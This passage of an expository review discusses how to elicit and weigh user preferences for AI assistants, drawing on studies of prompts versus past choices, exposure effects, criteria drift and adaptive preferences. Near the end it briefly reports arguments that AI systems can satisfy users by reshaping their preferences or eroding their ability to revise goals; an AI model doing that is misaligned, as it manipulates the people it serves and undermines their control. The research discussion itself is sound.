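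If the statement is a set of weights, a formula can apply it. Free text has to be interpreted, now often by a language model, which may make mistakes. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people play a six-round game with each of five AI agents that had different personalities. Players could talk with the agent before deciding whether to cooperate. They cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one. When language models predicted these decisions, their predictions followed what players said they would do but barely changed with the agent. A researcher should therefore have a second model or a person apply the same rules, to check that the result doesn't depend on who or what interprets the text.

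### Written prompts and earlier choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran a study of this kind with lotteries. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and then made 13 more choices. They could see their earlier choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Their bonus came from one lottery that either they or an agent had chosen, so they had a reason to write a useful prompt. Of the 296 people who finished, the researchers excluded six who wrote uninformative prompts and 23 who pasted text into theirs, leaving 267.

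The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, different information about each participant and had it predict the last 13 choices.

| What the agent received | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |

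The earlier choices did better than the participants' prompts by three points, which is a statistically clear margin but less than half a question per person. The prompts improved on the baseline by about six points and the choices by nine, so people's prompts conveyed most of what their choices did. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices matched 75 percent, which suggests that Claude was making good use of them.

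Two earlier choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the right pairs. Easy pairs, in which one lottery was plainly better, revealed little about the person. Hard pairs, in which the lotteries were closer in value, were more useful, as were "behavioural" pairs, which tested for common departures from economic theory. In one such test, people choose between a certain prize and an 80 percent chance of a larger one, and then between a 25 percent chance of the smaller prize and a 20 percent chance of the larger one. Both probabilities in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first, so under expected utility theory people should choose the same prize each time, but many switch.

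The calendar assistant would probably need more than two choices, because a meeting can matter for many unrelated reasons, whereas attitude to risk explains a lot about choices between lotteries. The later lotteries also closely resembled the earlier ones. Most of the easy and hard pairs were slight variations on earlier pairs, and two were the same pairs with ten times the money. This similarity favours earlier choices over a written rule, but the rule may be more useful in unfamiliar situations. A calendar team should therefore include some clashes in the second set that look nothing like those in the first.

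Claude's prompts show that a written description can contain nearly all the useful information in people's choices. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for participants' prompts, and used "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. Claude's prompts don't show why participants left information out. Participants may not have noticed the pattern in their choices, may not have known what the agent needed, or may not have wanted to write at length for a small bonus. Ellis and Huang found a smaller gap between the two agents when a participant's prompt resembled Claude's, but similarity explained only about 1 percent of the variation.

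AI-written prompts are not always better than those people write themselves. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, another language model, its own prompts matched 71 percent of choices, no better than the participants' prompts. With the prompts Claude had written, GPT-5.4 matched 74 percent. The other results were similar for both models, except when an agent had both the prompt and the choices and the two pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time.

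### Who does better with a prompt

The choice-based agent made better predictions for 46 percent of participants and the prompt-based agent for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. Ellis and Huang describe this as substantial variation between people, but chance could produce a similar split. The two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions, and the three-point gap implies that the choice-based agent was right in about 57 percent of those disagreements. If both rates were the same for every participant, then with only 13 questions each, the choice-based agent would still do better for about 48 percent of people and the prompt-based agent for about 30 percent by chance.

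The evidence is better that the gap varied with people's earlier choices. Participants who never departed from expected utility theory in the behavioural pairs did about equally well with either method. Each departure lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 points for choices. The researchers suggest that people with more complicated preferences find them harder to describe. If so, someone whose wishes about meetings have many exceptions may gain more from working through examples than someone who always wants to be asked.

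Participants also had to pick which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance. But if accuracy on 13 questions depends largely on luck, nobody could have predicted the winner reliably. Always picking the choice-based agent would have been right 62 percent of the time. Participants' estimates of each agent's accuracy are clearer evidence that people misjudge the two methods. On average, those who picked the prompt-based agent expected it to do better, but it did worse, and those who picked the choice-based agent greatly overestimated its lead. So a developer should not rely on users to know whether a written rule or a set of examples will describe them better.

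### Ranking what matters

A settings page might ask people to rank the factors that matter most to them instead of asking for a prompt. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of ranking with people's choices. Fifty people who handled email at work imagined being a project manager at a large technology company. They read about emails that were urgent or not, took much or little effort to answer, came from a more or less important sender, and were routine or new, with one scenario for each of the 16 combinations. Each person saw 15 pairs of emails and picked the one in each pair that they would rather have AI drafting help with, making 750 comparisons.

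Afterwards, participants ranked the four factors. Urgency came first with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But in their choices, urgency barely correlated with how strongly people preferred a scenario, while effort had a correlation of 0.60. The researchers then tried predicting the choices with three sets of weights.

| Source of weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Accuracy |
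|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' ranking | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

No AI drafted anything in this study, and participants learned nothing about an AI's abilities between choosing and ranking. Seeing what an AI can do therefore cannot explain the mismatch between their choices and their rankings. Lai and colleagues conclude that asking people what they want misleads designers, who should learn from people's behaviour instead.

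The accuracy figures only weakly support that advice. The weights from the ranking and those from the choices differ in accuracy by 3.6 points, or 27 of the 750 comparisons, and the weights from the ranking differ from equal weights by nine comparisons. The weights from the choices also had an advantage, because they were used to predict the same comparisons they came from. The best machine-learning model reached 60.5 percent accuracy on comparisons it had not trained on.

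The test is also weak evidence of how well any one person described their own preferences, because it used one set of weights for everybody. Those weights gave urgency a third more influence than effort, although participants had ranked the two almost equally. A fairer test would set weights from each person's ranking and use them to predict that person's later choices.

The exit survey may have contributed to the mismatch too. It asked how important each factor was to an email being "worth drafting", without mentioning AI. Someone could put urgency first because urgent emails need an answer, and still want AI help with long ones. The survey also listed the factors in the same order as the group's final ranking, so some people may have favoured the items at the top.

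The near-zero correlation for urgency has a margin of error of roughly 0.5 in either direction because there were only 16 scenarios. Each combination of factors also had just one scenario, so that scenario's details could affect the result. For example, in one urgent, low-effort email, a colleague needs a slide deck resent before a call that starts in a few minutes. An AI draft would hardly help with that, however much the person values help when time is short.

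Still, participants probably overstated how much urgency mattered. They mentioned it in 20 percent of the reasons they gave while choosing, more often than any other factor, but 66 percent of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid effort. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

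*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also compares answers to questions that measure different things, which limits what it can show about people's reliance on AI summaries. In the study, 278 people rated products before and after reading an AI summary and user reviews, then ranked the sources by helpfulness. An exploratory analysis found that in about 28 percent of cases, people ranked the reviews higher even though the summary had changed their rating more. But a review can be helpful by confirming someone's opinion, which would not change their rating.

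Other research finds that people know more about their own choices than these results suggest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, the average correlation between the weights people reported and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Decision scientists had predicted that people would do substantially worse. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the whole method they had used to choose.

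Even fairly good self-knowledge can lead to some wrong decisions. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* examined how parents choose schools. In one of its studies, using the weights parents reported instead of those implied by their choices would have changed 16 percent of 2,828 decisions. A calendar team could similarly report how many clashes the assistant would handle differently if it followed the user's stated rule instead of their earlier choices.

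### When the measure doesn't fit the words

A person may describe their preferences accurately and still seem inconsistent because the researcher measures the wrong thing. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined this possibility with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important certain qualities, such as being factual, safe or creative, were to them in an AI's responses. They then held up to seven conversations. In each, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven qualities, 1,396 people and 29,347 rated responses from 21 models.

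To check whether people rewarded the qualities they said they cared about, the researchers had to measure those qualities. One approach looked for signs in the text, such as numbers and capitalised words as a sign of being factual and informative, or phrases like "be careful" as a sign of safety. Another used how factual or safe other participants had found the model that wrote the response.

With the text measures, people who considered a quality more important did not, on average, reward it more (the effect of stated importance was 0.00 rating points). With other people's perceptions, the average effect was 0.85 points, so people who said they cared about a quality gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. This link disappeared when the researchers paired each stated priority with perceptions of a different quality, so it doesn't just reflect a general liking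 for good models.

Most of the text measures failed to capture what participants perceived. For instance, the number of numerals and capitalised words in a response had almost no relation to how factual people found it. At least part of the apparent articulation error therefore probably came from translating "factual" into something a computer could count. A researcher who used only the text measures might have concluded instead that people did not know what they wanted.

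This doesn't show that people know everything that affects their ratings. An effect of 0.85 points is small compared with that of length, which the survey didn't cover. Responses one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, after accounting for which model wrote them and the other measured features. The perception measure is also limited because it describes a model's average reputation rather than the particular response someone was rating. Unlike the email study, PRISM compares priorities stated beforehand with ratings of real responses, so any remaining mismatch could include an exposure effect.

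People's written feedback on actual conversations helped predict how they felt about length, but their ranking of the seven broad qualities did not. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in their feedback gave length less weight in their other conversations, and this also held when the researchers used only feedback from earlier conversations. The software that searched for these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the feedback may be more informative than this result shows.

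Even an accurate statement of someone's preferences may add little for a developer if most people want similar things. A model that ignored individual differences predicted which of two responses a person would rate higher with 65.8 percent accuracy. Adding written feedback, the most useful personal information, raised accuracy by 0.13 points, while a better model of general preferences raised it by 1.11 points.

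Choices can be an unreliable standard as well. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each person valued features such as length from half of that person's conversations, then repeated the calculation with the other half. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so few conversations, even if people have stable tastes. Comparing one person's stated priorities with estimates from six conversations would therefore mostly measure noise.

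People who choose more consistently do not necessarily choose in the way they say they do. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), the people who gave the most stable answers relied on very few factors but said that more factors mattered. They may have been describing everything they would consider in principle, including factors that seldom decide a case.

Suppose a user tells the calendar assistant, "Don't move important meetings without asking me," and the team measures importance by the number of people invited. The user then lets the assistant move a staff meeting with 40 people but not a talk with one supplier. The user may mean something else by "important", even though this looks like an articulation error. To check, the team can show the meetings to other people, explain the circumstances, and ask them to rate how important each one seems. If the user's choices follow those ratings but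 not the size of the meeting, the team should change its measure and keep the rule.

If the choices follow neither, the team can show the user two or three clashes where the rule and the choices disagree and ask what makes those cases different. The user might have forgotten an exception, such as meetings they do not need to attend. The team should then test the revised rule on new clashes, because a rule rewritten to fit old answers will match them better. A system that asks such questions itself could help people write more complete instructions. Neither these questions nor the match rate can show whether months of use would change what the user wants.

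## Measuring how preferences change after people see or use the system

One way to find out whether using an assistant changes what people want is to ask them before and after a demonstration. If 30 percent of people initially want the calendar assistant to move a meeting unasked, and 48 percent want that afterward, the demonstration seems to have raised support by 18 percentage points.

But using the assistant may not explain all of the difference between the two sets of answers. Answering the first questionnaire made people think about their diaries, perhaps for the first time. They may also have read news about AI or tried another product before answering the second. Some people give different answers each time for no particular reason. Anyone who disliked the assistant enough to leave the study never answered the second questionnaire.

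### Crossing the questionnaire with the demonstration

To separate these influences, the researcher can randomly assign people to four equal groups. Psychologists call this a Solomon four-group design, after Richard Solomon, who proposed it in 1949. Two groups answer a first questionnaire and two don't. One group from each pair then sees the demonstration, while the other spends the same time on something neutral, such as a demonstration of a currency converter. Afterwards, everyone answers the final questionnaire.

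The figures in this example are invented. They show how many people in each group said, at the end of the study, that they want the assistant to move a meeting without being asked.

| | Saw the demonstration | Did not see it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first questionnaire (30% at that point) | 48% | 34% | 14 points |
| Did not answer it | 44% | 30% | 14 points |
| Difference | 4 points | 4 points | |

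The demonstration accounts for 14 points of the 18-point rise and the questionnaire for the other 4. The group that had neither ended at 30 percent, the same as the initial figure, so outside events apparently had no effect. If it had ended at 36 percent, the team would have had to attribute six points to something other than the study.

The two effects may not simply add together. If the first group had ended at 58 percent, the demonstration would have added 24 points among people who had answered the first questionnaire and 14 among those who had not. People might have learned from the questionnaire what to look for in the demonstration. The smaller figure would then be a better guide to ordinary users, who don't fill in a questionnaire before using the assistant.

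A study like this needs about 95 people per group, or 380 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 14-point effect. Detecting the 4-point effect would take about 4,700 people, so a smaller study that finds no questionnaire effect does not rule one out.

A team that can run only two groups should drop the first questionnaire and compare people who see the demonstration with people who don't. It would still need roughly 370 people, and it would not know who had changed their mind. A rise in support from 30 to 44 percent could mean that 14 people in every hundred started supporting the idea and nobody stopped, or that 25 started and 11 stopped.

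### Judging the same thing twice

Another safeguard is to have people judge the same thing before and after. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, did this with 63 researchers at Duke University. In each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, every participant rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from 0 to 10. The human-written idea was the same both times, though participants did not know it would be repeated. Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas.

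Ratings of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but ratings of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44. When the team subtracted each person's change on the unchanged idea, the result was a loss of 0.16 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without that comparison, the 0.29-point rise could easily have passed for evidence that the tuning worked.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuning produced only temporary gains, but their data are also compatible with a lasting gain of 0.29. The rise in ratings for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant, and a correction based on one repeated idea per person is noisy. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could confidently distinguish the change from noise.

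The weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably between rounds. If this holds more generally, people's priorities may be more stable than their overall ratings. However, a study of 63 people could miss a modest change in priorities.

In the calendar study, the unchanged items could be written descriptions of scheduling clashes that a human secretary has to resolve. People learn nothing new about secretaries from a demonstration of the assistant, so if they become more willing to let the secretary move meetings, they have probably become more relaxed about their diaries in general. The team should use several clashes, because answers to any one will vary by chance.

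### Criteria drift

People can also change their standards while judging. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this criteria drift. They watched nine professionals use a tool for checking the output of language models. For most participants, the model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Participants approved or rejected individual outputs and wrote or edited criteria for a good one.

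Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to suit the model's behavior. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output that contained something else. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

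Adding a criterion after seeing an unexpected failure looks like learning, but relaxing a criterion from "all" to "most" is harder to interpret, because participants may have realised that their rule was needlessly strict or may have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on the particular outputs people saw, but they could not test this with nine people and sessions of about an hour. Some grades also did not reflect the participant's current opinion, since one person twice rejected an output only to be consistent with earlier grades.

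In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people (dietitians, mathematics teachers and lay people) to write criteria for AI answers about nutrition or algebra. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them or added more after reading three answers. Five language models did the same.

After reading the answers, all the groups wrote criteria about features explicitly present in them. The answers may have reminded people of things that mattered, or people may have treated them as a template. Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by language models may overfit to flawed answers. Their study had no group that revised its criteria without seeing any answers, so some of the new criteria may have come from having a second chance to think.

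To distinguish learning from accommodation, a team building a calendar assistant could show half its participants logs from an assistant that clearly reports every change it makes, and the other half logs from one that sends vague notices like "Your diary has been updated." Both groups would then judge the same new set of logs. If people who had seen the vague assistant were more willing to accept vague notices in the new logs, they would have adjusted their standards to what they had been shown. If both groups objected equally, the test would show no sign of accommodation.

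### Twenty-eight days of conversation

How people use a system can matter more than how long they use it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice, and to text or one of two voice modes. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, picking one or more of a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference.

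| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| All 981 people | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Every group used the AI, so the overall rise from 25.4 to 31.9 percent is only a before-and-after comparison. The comparison between topics is stronger evidence. People assigned non-personal topics answered the same questionnaires and used the same system over the same four weeks, but their preferences hardly changed. So the rise in the other two groups probably came from what people talked about rather than from the questionnaires or getting used to ChatGPT. Similarly, someone who spends a month using a calendar assistant only to book rooms may not become more willing to let it move meetings.

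However, the trial's groups differed before any conversations, when 31.6 percent of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2 percent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Dropout may explain it, since the researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. They adjusted for people's initial choice and still found that the odds of choosing AI afterwards were three times as high in the personal group. But this adjustment cannot account for people who left because they disliked confiding in a chatbot.

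The net change also understates how many participants changed their answer, because they moved in both directions. The test statistic that Shi and colleagues report for the overall rise implies that about 28 percent changed their answer, with roughly 17 percent starting to choose AI and 11 percent stopping. Presumably some of them changed their minds, while others would have answered differently on another day anyway.

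People were more likely to choose AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed empathy. However, the researchers did not vary the chatbot's empathy. People who were already starting to like the AI may have confided in it more and therefore received more sympathetic replies.

### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

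Most of the gap seems to come from a drop among people who talked to a person, rather than from the AI winning people over. Based on the number of people in each condition, 67.7 percent of those who talked to the AI had chosen AI beforehand, as had 62.2 percent of those who talked to a person. The share choosing AI rose by about 2 points after a chat with the AI and fell by about 17 points after a chat with a person. These changes are approximate because the before and after questions were worded differently. A third group that talked to nobody would have shown how much each kind of conversation contributed.

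Participants' ratings suggest that both conversations mattered because each corrected a belief that had been too pessimistic. On a seven-point scale, people found the AI 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected, and the human partner 1.23 points less judgemental. A study of a calendar assistant should therefore also consider the alternative of a human secretary, because someone who has never had one may be wrong about what it is like, as well as about the assistant.

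### Seeing the system make mistakes

Exposure can also turn people against a system that performs well. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed participants how well a statistical model, a human, both or neither made forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's later forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

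In these experiments, "algorithm aversion" came largely from seeing the model make mistakes, though the term can suggest that people dislike algorithms from the start. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and included a group that saw no forecasts, they have stronger evidence that exposure caused the change than a before-and-after comparison would provide.

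Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but less on the algorithm than on the human once they knew both and had seen them err. Showing people that the adviser could learn offset this effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

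That last result matters for the five options in the calendar study. Someone who has seen the assistant make a mistake might no longer let it move a meeting unasked but still accept "propose a new time for approval", which lets them correct its choice. A questionnaire that offered only "let it act" or "don't use it" would exaggerate how far they had turned against the assistant.

### Seeing only one version

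Trying several versions of a system can show people that the instructions they would have given don't mean what they thought. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017), people drove in a simulator and later rode in simulated autonomous cars with different driving styles. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but believed it was their own. A car told to "drive like me" that copied their actual driving would have been too aggressive for them.

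The study was small and did not measure the same preference before and after the rides. The mismatch may therefore be closer to an articulation error than an exposure effect, since people were wrong about their own driving. Letting people ride in several simulated cars still revealed a mismatch that a written question about driving style would probably have missed.

When people see only one version of a system, they may ask for whatever it lacks. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles, each under only one of three conditions in the main task. A third had no AI help, a third could request help with a button, and a third set a timer so that the AI would step in after they had been inactive for a while.

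Two people who had the button suggested that the AI should step in when they were stuck, and one person who had the timer would have preferred a button. None of them knew that the other version existed. Three comments are too few to show how common such wishes are, but they show how a designer who tested only one version could mistake a reaction to it for a general preference.

Luo and colleagues asked people who had no AI help what kind they would want. Of the 12 who planned their moves systematically, ten preferred to request help themselves. Yet people who received help automatically on a timer rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who requested it with a button. This might mean that people underestimate how much they will like unprompted help, but the difference was statistically significant only after adjusting for how often people had used the help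 or how far they had got. Those adjustments can distort the comparison, because the type of help may have affected both.

A calendar team should therefore show people several options before asking which they prefer. If a session is too short for all five, the team can show different pairs to different groups, in random order. The team should also ask participants who have seen only "move and report" what they would give up in return for more questions, because asking what they would change invites them to name whatever is missing.

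### Changes in approval habits

Usage logs can cover far longer periods than laboratory studies. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) studied use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it proceed automatically. New users used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among highly experienced users.

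Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have replaced some step-by-step approval with watching the agent and intervening when necessary. A survey question about whether people want "more or less control" would not capture this change, because experienced users approve less often but interrupt more.

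The figures do not show that experience caused the change, because users chose whether to keep using the agent. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always approve automatically and the other 800 never do. If 80 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second keep using the agent, 160 automatic approvers and 240 others remain. The share using automatic approval doubles from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their preference.

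Experienced users may have started out more enthusiastic, or may use the agent for different work. Some may switch on automatic approval because they are tired of clicking, not because they trust the agent more. To measure the effect of experience, a developer would need to follow the same users over time, including those who stop using the agent, and ask them why they changed the setting. The developer could also randomly vary how soon it offers new users automatic approval, which would help show whether their habits come from experience or from the options they see first.

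### Which way exposure moves preferences

Whether exposure makes people more or less willing to use a system seems to depend mainly on how the experience compares with what they expected. They tend to become more willing when the system does better than they feared at the task in question, as with conversations about personal matters. They tend to become less willing when they see mistakes they had not expected, particularly if a human alternative seems safer. An introduction that raises expectations can therefore reverse the effect, even if the system performs identically. Experience with unrelated tasks may have little effect.

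This also means that one demonstration can move people in opposite directions. Suppose the calendar assistant picks the right meeting 95 percent of the time and each participant watches it handle ten randomly chosen clashes. About 60 percent of participants will see no mistakes. The other 40 percent will see at least one, which suggests a success rate of 90 percent or lower. The break-even point in the earlier time calculation was 95 percent, so the first group would want the assistant to act and the second would want it to ask.

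The average change could be close to zero even if nearly everyone changed their mind. The team can avoid this by showing each person 20 clashes in which the assistant makes exactly one mistake, which matches its actual success rate. The team should also vary whether the mistake comes early or late, because people may react differently to an assistant that fails on its second move than to one that fails after eighteen correct moves.

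## Deciding which preference to follow when they differ

Suppose a user says in March that the calendar assistant should always ask before moving meetings, then says in September that it should move them without asking. The developer has to follow one answer or find a compromise. According to *Moral Change or Noise?*, the developer needs to know why the preference changed to do this. The developer can give the newer answers more weight if the user has thought the matter through, but needs a method that tolerates noise if the answers vary at random.

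One argument for following the later answer is that the user had more information when they gave it. This assumes that they learned something true about the assistant and changed their mind because of it. The argument for following the earlier answer is that the user gave it before habit, persuasion or dependence could affect them. This assumes that one of those influences, rather than knowledge, produced the new answer. Less obviously, it also assumes that the earlier answer was sound enough to go back to.

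### Informed preferences

Philosophers and economists face a similar problem when they define welfare as people getting what they prefer, because people sometimes prefer things out of ignorance. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes three versions of this view. The first counts people's actual preferences, and the second counts the ideal preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the third, which counts the informed preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement.

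Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that nobody can know first-hand what months of an AI's company are like and still judge as someone who has never had it. But a preference can be informed without full information. Someone using an AI calendar assistant mainly needs to know how often it picks the right meeting, how serious its mistakes are, and how much time its questions take.

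Critics object that something is not good for a person just because they prefer it, even if the preference is well informed. Fumagalli replies that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people better than satisfying ill-informed and inconsistent ones. A developer can use that weaker claim without deciding what welfare is.

Fumagalli also describes a rule from the economists Bernheim and Rangel for choices that vary with circumstances irrelevant to welfare. The rule leaves it indeterminate which option is better for the person, unless one of the choices rests on a demonstrable mistake about the options. If the March user had read that the assistant was right 99 times in 100 but pictured one that was right 75 times, the March answer rested on such a mistake. If neither answer rests on a mistake, the rule does not favour the later one.

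### Three changes of mind

The later answer is easiest to defend when a user learns that the assistant is reliable. As the earlier time calculation showed, a higher success rate is enough to change the answer from "ask" to "act", so this user's priorities may not have changed. But the user may have learned less than they think. Ruling out a success rate of 95 percent or lower, with 95 percent confidence, takes 59 correct moves in a row, which is more than a year at one clash a week. The developer can pool many users' records and tell each of them the actual rate.

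Suppose the assistant moves meetings and reports each change. The user checks every report at first, then stops because checking is tedious. If a check takes 30 seconds and always catches a mistake in time to save 20 minutes of repairs, it is worth doing when the assistant is wrong more than 2.5 percent of the time. At an error rate of 1 percent, the user is right to stop. At 5 percent, each skipped check saves 30 seconds but leads to an average of one minute of repairs.

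This user has learned that checking is tedious but not whether it is necessary, and is less likely to find out while the reports go unread. The developer should therefore not treat unread reports as permission to give the assistant more freedom. But the user may have underestimated the tedium in March, so going back to the March answer isn't clearly right. A weekly summary, or checks on only the riskiest moves, might suit the user better than either option.

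The hardest case is a user who comes to prefer AI company after weeks of use, as some people did in the 28-day trial. This user may have learned that the AI is a better listener than they expected, which supports following the later preference. But they may also have seen their friends less during those weeks, so human company now takes more effort to arrange.

Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. Elster's example in *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition) is a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Keeping the grapes from him deprives him of nothing he wants, but his opinion is a poor justification for doing so, since he thinks them sour only because he cannot have them. Similarly, if an AI companion has helped to crowd out a user's friendships, the user's lack of interest in friends is a poor justification for the companion.

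Other philosophers doubt that adaptation itself is the problem. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) argues that if such preferences are problematic, "it cannot be because they are adaptive". A footballer who takes up chess after an injury has also adapted, and few people would object. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and distinguishes good ones from bad by how the person appraises them.

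Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for someone from one point in time and bad from another. After an experience has transformed a person, what they now want may be better for them than the alternative, even though their earlier self would have done better to take a different path. If this applies to AI companions, a developer could harm current users by suddenly withdrawing a companion they rely on, and still have good reason not to lead new users to rely on one.

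### Checking that both answers are preferences

All this assumes that the user had a preference each time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers who train models on human ratings should check this assumption before deciding how to combine the ratings. They add measurement artefacts to the non-attitudes, constructed preferences and genuine preferences described earlier, and recommend handling each kind of answer differently.

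| Kind of answer | Calendar example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no view behind the answer | Someone ticks "notify me" to finish the survey | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: put together on the spot | "Ask me" when the question mentions mistakes, "act" when it mentions interruptions | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
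| Measurement artefact: produced by a fault in the measurement | Someone thinks "move" means changing the room | Fix the question or screen the respondents |
| Genuine preference: a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Someone gives the same answer on different days and to different wordings | Use it |

Four tests of a stated preference have been proposed. Asking the same question again later can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Reversing the order of the options can reveal careless answering. Asking about related cases shows whether the person has a coherent position.

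Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where someone's two ratings of an identical response differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because every case was chosen for its inconsistency. The classification also depended partly on the content of the exchange. For example, they classified all the inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes, on the grounds that nobody has a reason to hold a strong view about a greeting.

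They also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the raters also rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts.

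Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent, which may partly explain the pattern. Filtering out inconsistent raters could then remove people with lenient views as well as careless people. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

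For the calendar assistant, the team should repeat and reword the March question before anyone uses the system. If the team waits until September, a real change of mind will look like a non-attitude. Passing these tests doesn't show that an answer deserves to be followed, because habit can also produce very stable answers. The user who stopped checking might say every week, however the question is worded, that they don't want to check.

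### Systems that shape what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers cannot avoid the choice by following whatever users want at the moment, because AI systems help to shape the preferences they are supposed to satisfy. A system can satisfy its users by serving them better or by changing what they want, and their satisfaction does not show which has happened. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that an AI could pursue someone's stated goal while gradually making them less able to revise it.

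Kanwal and Tran therefore model preferences as something that changes along with the world:

(*x*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

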